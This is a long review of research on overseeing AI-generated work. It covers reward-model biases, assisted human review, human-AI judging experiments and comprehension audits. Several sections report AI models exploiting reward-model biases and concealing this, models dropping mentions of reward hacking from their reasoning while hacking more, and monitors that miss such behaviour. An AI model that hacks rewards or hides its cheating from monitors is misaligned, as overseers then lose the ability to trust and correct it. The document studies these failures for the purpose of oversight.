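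Keegan Ryan, a cryptographer at the security company Trail of Bits, published a separate assessment the next day, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). He also noted that the theorem concerns extremely large lattices and advised organisations to keep using the standards. He wrote that hurried changes would put them at greater risk than the attack. He expected it to take weeks or months to establish what the results mean for the standards.

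#### Judgements that no proof could settle

CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect better versions of the attack soon, but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. It recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum encryption, choose the highest security level they can and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. These recommendations depend on forecasts and on comparing risks. For example, breaking older encryption would take far fewer quantum resources.

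Anthropic also said it had found no better attacks on unstructured lattices, and no better attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. A proof checker can't confirm that no better attacks exist, because a failed search produces no proof to check. How reassuring the result is depends on how hard the models tried. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each. The agents in Anthropic's alignment studies kept records of this kind, listing failed methods as well as successful ones.

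### Which judgements remain

| Device | What reviewers no longer have to judge | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden benchmark | Whether a promising idea will raise the score | Whether the score measures what matters, and which side effects to check |
| Paper frozen before the results | Whether the author changed the explanation to fit the result | Whether the explanation is right, and how many other attempts there were |
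| AI check of code against paper | Most differences between the two | Whether the monitor is reliable |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether each step follows | Whether the theorem states what its author meant, and whether it matters |

The right-hand column has fewer judgements, so people can spend more time on each one. But most of them are fuzzy, and a mistake in one can affect hundreds of results. These devices help least with an overall safety assessment, because nobody has a formal definition of a safe model to give to a proof checker, and a benchmark can cover only failures that somebody has already noticed.

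Chen and colleagues recognise that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier ones. People could check its predictions for past generations against what happened, but they would have to decide how far to trust its forecast for a new, more capable model before they could check it.

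## Training and inspecting reward models with assisted judgement

People can judge only a sample of what an AI system produces, but training needs a score for every attempt. A reward model supplies the missing scores by predicting what reviewers would have preferred. If a critic or a debate helps reviewers judge the sample better, the reward model should improve too. But it will also learn any errors that the reviewers and their assistants share.

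### From choices to scores

In assisted review, a reviewer reads a critic's comments or a debate before choosing the better of two outputs. The reward model gives each output a score, s. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a reviewer prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred by a reviewer. An output that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the reviewers' choices as well as possible. If reviewers prefer one kind of output to another in a fraction p of comparisons, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(p/(1 − p)).

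Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a high score means that reviewers would prefer an output to most alternatives, not that it is sound. If every proposal for a safety method is bad, the least bad one still gets the highest score. A laboratory that wants to accept or reject proposals by score therefore has to find out separately what score is good enough.

Careless reviewing does limited damage. Suppose reviewers pick the better output 90% of the time, so the reward model scores it 2.2 points higher than the other. If they chose at random in a third of the comparisons, they would pick it 77% of the time, and it would still score 1.2 points higher.

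### When reviewers regularly miss one flaw

Reviewers who regularly make the same mistake can rank worse reports above better ones. Suppose an AI system writes reports of experiments, and in one report out of ten it tunes the method on the test data, which makes the results look better but the report worthless. Reviewers who notice this prefer a sound report, but those who miss it prefer the flawed one 80% of the time because of its results.

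How often reviewers notice then decides what the model learns. The example borrows the rates at which Saunders and colleagues' reviewers found hidden flaws, 27% alone and 45% with a critic. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of a flawed report by e^(d/β), where d is the flawed report's lead in score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the results are:

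| Reviewers notice the flaw | Flawed report preferred | Its lead in score | Flawed reports after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (alone) | 58% | +0.34 | 77% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 45% (with critic) | 44% | −0.24 | 1% |

A critic can therefore be enough to turn training in the right direction even if reviewers using it still miss more than half the flaws. Reviewers who miss that many would, however, be far too unreliable to approve a single important proposal.

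The result depends heavily on the flaw being equally hard to notice every time. Suppose that of the ten flawed reports in every hundred, eight have an obvious version of the flaw that assisted reviewers notice 55% of the time, and two have a subtle version that they notice 5% of the time. The average is still 45%. But if the reward model scores the two versions separately, the subtle one has a lead of 1.15, and after training more than 99.9% of reports contain it. Reviewers would then notice about 5% of flaws instead of 45%, with no change in their skill.

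Real training seldom reaches this ideal endpoint, and developers can collect new comparisons as the outputs change. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike warned that the outputs may change faster than developers update the reward model. New comparisons would help developers keep the reward model current, but they would not correct for a flaw that reviewers still can't see.

### Recursive reward modelling

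Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018 to extend training on human judgements to work that people cannot judge alone. As an algorithm, it goes roughly like this:

1. People judge outputs on tasks they understand. Developers train a reward model on these judgements and use it to train AI assistants.
2. Developers choose a harder task and work out what would help someone judge it, such as finding bugs or checking statistics. People judge attempts at each of these assistance tasks, using existing assistants if necessary, and developers train new assistants on the results.
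3. People judge outputs on the harder task with the new assistants' help. Developers train another reward model on these judgements and use it to train a model that does the task.
4. Developers use the more capable model to build the next assistants, and start again with a harder task.

An AI assistant helping someone review a paper by an automated alignment researcher might look for places where the code does something the paper doesn't mention. A person who could not review the whole paper can often tell whether one such discrepancy is real. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said that evaluating work is easier than doing it, that assistance makes evaluation easier still, and that the same advantage applies again when assistants help people evaluate the assistants.

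The method requires every assistance task to be easier to judge than the task it helps with, or the chain never reaches a question that people can answer alone. People have to accept the assistants' true objections and reject the false ones. The assistants must also find the mistakes that the new model makes, which is doubtful if they learned from the same data and rewards as that model. Leike expected the method to work far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely.

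Some people class recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification, an older proposal in which a model learns to imitate a person working with AI assistants. Leike thinks objections to the imitation version do not always apply to recursive reward modelling, because reward modelling, unlike imitation, benefits from evaluation being easier than generation.

#### How errors could build up

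A simple model shows what matters over several rounds. Suppose people make new errors in 2% of their judgements in each round, and each error the assistants have learned causes m errors in the next round:

next error rate = 2% + m × current error rate

If people catch most of the assistants' errors and m is 0.5, the error rate never rises above 4%. If training amplifies errors faster than people catch them and m is 1.5, the rate goes from 2% in the first round to 26% in the fifth. Measuring m requires correct answers in every round, which get harder to find as the tasks get harder.

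Leike's main safeguard is for people to keep evaluating the assistants. He objected to assuming that an assistant trained on easy tasks will behave well on hard ones, because developers who stop evaluating are "flying blind" and may not learn until far too late that the assumption has failed. He argued that people should be able to judge each assistance task separately, then use that help to judge the larger task. If each judgement needs four assistance tasks, and each of those needs four more, checking all the assistance behind one judgement takes 20 extra judgements. Developers can check a random sample instead, but this is likely to miss rare, deliberate sabotage.

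Developers might also hope that a capable reward model will learn to judge correctly despite its judges' errors. In the weak-to-strong supervision experiments described in Leike's talk, the strong model clearly outperformed its weak teacher on a range of ordinary language tasks, but barely did so at predicting people's preferences. Wen and colleagues' agents later found methods that did much better on preferences, though not clearly better in production training. Leike also cautioned that people are not small models, and their errors may be easier or harder to overcome.

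Training can also make each round's outputs harder to judge. In another experiment that Leike described, OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct solutions that also convinced a small verifier, while a "sneaky" model tried to get wrong solutions past the same verifier. People became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions. But the model solved considerably fewer problems than when it was trained for correctness alone, so a developer would have to give up some ability to get work that people can check.

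### Checks for training and checks for people

OpenAI's deployed code reviewer raises few false alarms, but for training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer over-sensitive checks that flag as many potential mistakes as possible.

A made-up example shows why both choices can be right. Of 1,000 code changes, 50 are flawed. A sensitive check flags 95% of the flawed changes and 40% of the sound ones, while a quiet check flags 50% of the flawed changes and 2% of the sound ones.

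| Check | Real alarms | False alarms | Average penalty, flawed | Average penalty, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 47.5 | 380 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Quiet | 25 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

A person using the sensitive check would look into eight false alarms for every real one and soon give up. In training, nobody has to read the alarms, because each one simply subtracts one point from the model's reward. The sensitive check separates flawed from sound code by 0.55 points on average, slightly more than the quiet check's 0.48. More importantly, the quiet check misses half the flaws, and if it always misses the same kinds, the model can learn to produce those.

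False alarms are harmless in training only if they are fairly random. If a check always objects to an unusual but correct method, the model will stop using it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to pass its checks may write overcautious or stylised code, which would also make later review harder. They recommend against using the same verifier to train the model and to help people review its work, and they train the reviewer that helps people as a separate task.

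Training checks can also use extra information about the task, such as exactly what the code must do. A reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer wanted, so an objection that would justify a penalty in training may be wrong in practice.

### Probing a reward model with altered inputs

Someone also has to judge the reward model itself. A reviewer can do this by changing one feature of an answer, keeping the rest the same, and seeing how the score changes. The reviewer would learn nothing from reading the parameters of a model like Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model that has about eight billion of them.

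*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time. Across the features tested, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The training data was part of the cause. Features such as length and formatting can differ between the answers people chose and those they rejected, so a reward model can learn to score these features instead of quality.

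Better reviewers would not remove every bias, though. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models and found that each model's values depended on the language model it was built from. Developers build a reward model by adapting an existing language model, so it has already learned a great deal before its training on human judgements begins.

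Some of these faults persist years after developers learned of them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found that scores depended on the order of the answers and on whether the style resembled a particular model's. Some of the simpler biases followed a recognisable direction in the reward model's internal activity. The researchers could reduce these without retraining the model or making its scores worse overall, but other biases resisted this method.

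### Searching for unknown faults

Probing works only for features that somebody thinks of testing. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had AI models propose the features in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. Their program samples answers to questions on one topic, scores them with the reward model, and asks a language model which features the high-scoring answers share. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature. The program keeps the features that most raise the reward model's score and most reduce an AI judge's preference for the answer, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. It then asks for variations on those features and repeats the process.

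Wang and colleagues ran this search on Skywork-V2-8B with 20 topics. It produced 17 candidate biases from seven of the topics, and 10 held up on new questions for both the reward model and the judge. The oddest discovery began with a sampled answer that contained a typo. The search first tried spelling mistakes and repeated words, which lowered the reward model's scores, then extra spaces between words, which raised them. In the final round, answers with three spaces between words scored 0.41 higher on average, but the judge preferred them only 3% of the time.

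More important for research, the reward model favoured answers with a made-up quotation from an official when people asked about events that had never happened. In a broader test, Wang and colleagues found that adding plausible invented details raised the score by 2.52 on average. By the preference formula, that lead means a 93% chance that people would prefer the invented details, but the judge preferred them 16% of the time. The lead is about seven times as large as the one that raised flawed reports from 10% to 77% in the worked example, so a model trained on these scores could quickly learn to invent evidence.

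The choice of questions also affected what the search found. The reward model gave higher scores to answers with lists when the questions were how-to questions, but not for questions in general, so a test on general questions would have missed this preference. None of the 20 topics was research review, and a reward model for experiment reports may have quite different faults.

The judge is the main weakness of the method. The program counts something as a bias only if the reward model and the judge disagree about it, so it cannot find a mistake that they share. Wang and colleagues checked the results by hand, which removes false discoveries but does not recover missed biases. They also planted biases to test how many the search would find, but this only tests for biases that somebody has already thought of.

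Other researchers have used automated searches to repair reward models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 pairs of answers to identify six features that a reward model seemed to favour, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Favouring numerical statements of uncertainty would be a particular problem in safety research, where a precise estimate of risk can look careful without being accurate. Training on examples that targeted the six features improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used the reward model itself to guide the search for its failures, so it needed no list of features.

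*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time shifts optimisation pressure to the biases that remain. In the worked example, likewise, penalising the obvious flaw leaves the subtle one as the easiest way to a high score. A laboratory therefore needs to repeat the search for flaws after each correction, using outputs from the newly trained model.

### Auditing a model that exploits its reward model

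Reviewers can also look for faults in the model trained on the scores. In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind audit to test whether people could find out that a model was exploiting biases in reward models. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model's creators trained it on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, then trained it to exploit most of them and to conceal this.

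Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had its weights and training data and found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send it messages and failed to find it. UNU, the United Nations University, credits much of the success to sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Because only one team was restricted to messages, the audit is weak evidence about how much the extra access helped, but later work also suggests that it helped.

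Anthropic then gave the challenge to an AI agent that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The agents succeeded mainly by searching the training data and using the interpretability tools. Anthropic had used this challenge while developing the agent, so the success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar problem.

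Sheshadri and colleagues built an open version of the model, which revealed its secret even less often than the original. Two indirect ways of questioning revealed something in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original, but almost nothing in the new model. One feature inside the new model was active when the model exploited very different biases, such as recommending films or giving numbers needless decimal places. The researchers do not know whether an audit team would have recognised what the feature meant.

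The new model also exploited biases that it had read about but never been rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently learned something closer to "do whatever reward models score highly" than a list of specific tricks, so removing the known biases from a reward model might not fix a model that had already learned to look for biases.

These audits were easier than a real one in one respect. The training data contained documents describing the biases, so a team could find them by searching for the right words. An ordinary reward model's faults are not documented in this way.

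### A penalty on the wrong text

A reward can also go wrong because of what the grader sees. Google examined a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

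The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, which a reviewer counting those words would have reported as a large improvement. But signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

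Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. This isn't evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since a model may learn to hack more in either run.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed models' chain of thought (CoT), their written reasoning, to the training signal. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that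 graders at OpenAI saw the reasoning in 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' scores or on how well people could monitor the model through its reasoning. Redwood Research mostly agreed, but noted that a small effect could still matter over a very large training run. If a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about 15 per million attempts overall, and lost reward only in those, it could learn not to mention this while its general monitoring score stayed the same. The review estimated about a 3% chance that OpenAI's models had learned to suppress something of this sort.

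People who review AI-generated research would lose a lot if agents' reasoning stopped revealing their attempts to cheat. Chen and colleagues' monitor found such attempts partly because the agents still revealed them in their reasoning, and a reviewer with only the finished paper would have had much less evidence. OpenAI now has an automated system that looks for training runs where graders can see the model's reasoning, so it can catch this mistake without first noticing its effects on a model.

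Even if graders never see a model's reasoning, training may still teach the model to leave incriminating details out of it. In small experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning, although the penalty applied only to the answer.

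## Experiments with people and AI judging together

Critics and debates are useful in review only if people judge better with them than without them, and in most experiments they do. But a laboratory could also leave the verdict to the AI, and people with assistance outperform the AI alone much less often. For example, the critiques contractors wrote with CriticGPT were not clearly better than CriticGPT's unedited ones. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recount in *Confirmation bias*. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, which will increasingly be the case when people review AI-generated research.

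### Non-experts with a chatbot, 2022

Testing whether people have supervised a model well requires someone who knows the right answers. In 2021, Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end.

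Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simpler version with an Anthropic chatbot. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Five people answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exams. Another five answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Everyone answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it.

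People using the chatbot got 75% of the exam questions right, while people working alone got 57% and the chatbot alone, with the best prompting, got 66%. On the stories, the same three scores were 77%, 49% and 67%. Combining the participants' votes raised the assisted scores to 78% on the exam questions and 86% on the stories, still below the 90% and 94% expected of experts.

These averages exclude one person from each task. The two scored 84% and 89% without help, beating the model, and the design requires participants who know less than the model does. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which reviewers of new research never do. Even with this feedback they were overconfident. On exam questions where their combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, only 81% of the answers were right.

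Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and doubted that the participants had learned to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. On exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, and the same was true in a replication. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this does not mean that talking to the model did harm. But it is consistent with participants simply answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest.

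A simple calculation shows how much of the improvement this rule could explain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 57%, the unassisted result. If they copied the model instead of guessing, and it was right 57% of the time, they would score 76%, almost exactly the assisted result. (The model's overall score without special prompting was 57%.) On the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, five points below what participants scored. They may have gained those points by checking the model's answers, since they described asking the chatbot for quotations and looking them up in the text.

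The rule stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

### Recchia's two studies

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few participants would know anything about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In both studies, it was right on 75% of the questions.

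In the first study, 192 people from a recruitment website answered four questions each. They made a guess, said how confident they were, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Before the conversation, half of them read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by copying the model every time. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant. Telling some participants about a possible bonus of £6 did not improve accuracy either.

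The model got exactly one of each participant's questions wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered that question correctly. These corrections raised the group's accuracy by about nine percentage points relative to the model's. But participants also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers, which lowered their accuracy by about 13 points. To beat the model, they would have needed to be much better at choosing when to disagree with it.

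The arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They read the 72 conversations to see how people found the right answer. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 changed its answer. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several of its replies. Neither approach would work well against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

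The second study gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each researched 48 questions online, for about 20 minutes per question. They recorded how likely they thought each answer was before and after seeing GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and again after their research. Half of them also got a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

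The list made no overall difference. People who had it scored 73%, and those who saw only the answer scored 74%. In the first of two recruitment rounds, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second round, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer and had more freedom over how long to spend. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would have helped a non-expert, so the study is a weak test of what good guidance could do.

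Ten other people did the research without any AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to compare averages reliably, but their scores varied two to three times as much as those of people who had seen GPT-4's answer. This suggests that seeing the answer moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers towards GPT-4's own 75%.

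#### Confirmation bias

People on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it for twenty minutes, even when the answer was wrong and the research should have exposed at least some of the mistakes. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports an existing view. Someone who expects GPT-4 to be right may find a source that supports one of its claims and become more confident in the whole answer.

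This explanation is plausible, but misleading search results could have had the same effect. To tell the two apart, the study would have needed a large group that researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

Recchia and colleagues warn that the bias could arise even if nobody shows the reviewer an answer. Suppose a company asks someone to judge whether a very capable model is truthful about its own alignment. The reviewer can guess what the model would say and knows that it is usually right about other things. They may also know which verdict the company wants.

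The researchers list several limits of their work. Both forms of help were very simple, every question had only two options, and some participants may not have tried hard. In the first study, people spent a median of seven minutes on a question and could not look anything up. Still, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped people do better than they would by just reading the answer a modern frontier model preferred.

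### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

Google DeepMind got a better result by having people judge only some of the cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI system searched the web, selected quotations and reasoned its way to a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

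The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of the workers judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with these 280 sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than the people were. They compared ten groups, averaging 72 workers each, who saw different parts of the AI's work. Three of the groups show the pattern best. (Jain and colleagues do not state the 45% in the table, but it follows from their other figures.)

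| What workers saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Of the forms of help tested, the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Only search results combined with quotations selected by the AI significantly improved overall accuracy. Search results alone made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI's choice of what to read.

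Another group saw two write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate. They scored 64.9%, slightly worse than people without help, though the difference was not significant. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they may have ignored it, since they had twice as much text to read as any other group. The model had not been trained to argue for both sides, so this is not strong evidence against debate, which helped the non-expert judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

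In a follow-up, 264 workers judged sentences with the help of search results and quotations, and the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of this gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. By a later round, individual workers without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The combined system reached 90.3% in that round when workers had no assistance, and the quotations no longer helped significantly. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence were now less accurate than those who worked alone.

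#### The mistakes nobody sees

Sorting cases by confidence works only if the AI has low confidence in the answers it is likely to get wrong. In this experiment it mostly did, but only about 111 of its roughly 236 mistakes were among the 280 sentences that went to people. No person in the combined system looked at the other 125, because the AI had high confidence in its answers.

For AI-generated research, the confident cases that people don't review could contain the worst errors. An AI reviewer that shares a false assumption with the author will be confident in the result, and one that is hiding a flaw can report high confidence. A laboratory could check a random sample of the confident cases to estimate how many errors it is missing. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

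| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation with the model | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 73% | 75% | 73–74% |
| Jain and colleagues, cases split by confidence | 81% | 88% | 91% |

People improved on the AI when they had something it lacked. In 2022 this was probably their own knowledge, and at Google DeepMind it was better judgement on a set of cases that the researchers could identify in advance. A reviewer of AI-generated research needs a similar advantage, such as knowing what an experiment is for or being able to rerun it.

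### AI feedback to conference reviewers

For the largest experiment with working reviewers, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system that read reviews submitted to the AI conference ICLR 2025 and privately sent the reviewers suggestions. It looked for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and rude remarks, and did not try to improve the reviewers' verdicts directly. If a reviewer objected that an assumption was strong, for example, the system might suggest that the reviewer explain when the assumption would fail.

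The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers revised 27% of these, compared with 9% of the reviews in the control group. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of original and revised reviews, two AI researchers preferred the revised one 89% of the time. These pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the average benefit across all reviews was presumably much smaller.

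The feedback had little visible effect on decisions. Average scores did not change significantly, and the conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is not surprising, because the system rarely pointed out a factual misunderstanding. To avoid inventing errors, it did so only when it was certain and could quote the passage the reviewer had missed. The experiment shows that AI can make reviews clearer, but it could not test whether the verdicts became more accurate, because nobody knew which papers were sound.

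AI can affect verdicts when reviewers use it to write their reviews. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) studied ICLR 2024 and found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. Higher scores are an improvement only if the papers deserved them. For a laboratory worried about accepting bad proposals, a shift towards leniency would be more dangerous than a shift towards harshness.

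### Why people stop checking

Over-reliance on an AI assistant can be reasonable for a reviewer. If the assistant is usually right and checking takes 20 minutes, a reviewer who is paid by the item or behind schedule will often do better by agreeing without checking. The few wrong verdicts then harm the people who depend on them.

Requiring people to click "approve" does not solve this. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) gave 63 people a tool that drafts literature reviews and stops at several points until the user confirms the result. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more. The survey measured reported trust, not whether people missed errors, so it is only a hint of what happens at such checkpoints.

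Warnings and money did not help much at Google DeepMind either. Every assisted group saw warnings that the AI's information could be misleading. In a separate test, workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of answers right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

A heavy workload could make these problems worse. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence that people defer to machines more under heavy mental load, and suggest that their list of research questions may have divided participants' attention. But none of these experiments reproduces the workload of an engineer who supervises dozens of agents. Jain and colleagues, for example, analysed at most 42 judgements per worker in their main comparison. Any estimate of how months of such work would affect a reviewer's accuracy is therefore mostly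 a guess.

Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need to disagree with an AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and did not save them much time on average. Reviewers need these same skills to check a critic's comment. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

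The workers at Google DeepMind got better at judging with practice, so contact with AI does not always make people worse at it. They may have improved because they were still making every judgement themselves.

### Evidence first, advice later

The best-supported remedy is to show reviewers the AI's evidence without its conclusion. A reviewer could see an experiment's relevant log entries, the suspicious lines of code and the result of a repeated run, and decide what they mean before reading the AI's opinion. In the Google DeepMind study, this kind of help improved accuracy without causing over-reliance, at least until the workers became more skilled.

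However, the AI still chooses the evidence. A program ensured that the quotations in that study were genuine, but it could not ensure that they were representative. An AI system trained to win approval could learn to select genuine quotations that give a false impression. A second system that looks for opposing evidence might help, although workers who saw complete write-ups for both sides did no better.

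A related remedy is for reviewers to decide for themselves before they see any advice. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people and AI did worse together when the AI gave its answer first. Several participants in Bowman and colleagues' own study also found it useful to ask the chatbot about individual facts before asking for its answer. Jain and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures such as requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. People liked these measures less than easier ones, according to Islam and colleagues, so reviewers may try to avoid them.

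Recchia's results suggest that making a quick first guess is not enough to keep people from deferring to a model. Participants in both studies recorded a guess before they saw the model's answer, and many still deferred to it. Their guesses in the first study were barely better than chance, so they had little reason to stick to them. Neither study had a group that skipped the guess, so the results do not show whether guessing first helped.

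A serious independent attempt by the person could be much more useful. Suppose a person who has done their own research is right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. On questions with two possible answers, they will agree about 62% of the time, and 89% of the answers they agree on will be right. They will disagree on the other 38%, which clearly need more work. If the person reads the AI's answer first and tends to adopt it, they will agree more often, but their agreement will be much weaker evidence that the answer is right. However, an independent attempt requires the person to do the whole review without help, which is possible only for work they can judge unaided to some extent.

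### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test reviewers' understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of AI-assisted research, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling its contributors, then call them to a meeting at short notice so that they have no time to learn the material first. The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

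For every important aspect of the design, the code and the process, at least one person must show a thorough understanding. The requirements for the findings and their analysis are somewhat lower, and nobody has to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field understands. The auditors try to establish what people understood when they approved the work, and give no credit for anything learned later. If the contributors fail, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the whole team can lose its permission to release anything. Individuals face no disciplinary action, because people who fear punishment have a strong reason to hide what they do not know.

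A laboratory can audit only a small sample of its research. If a fraction q of all contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)^n

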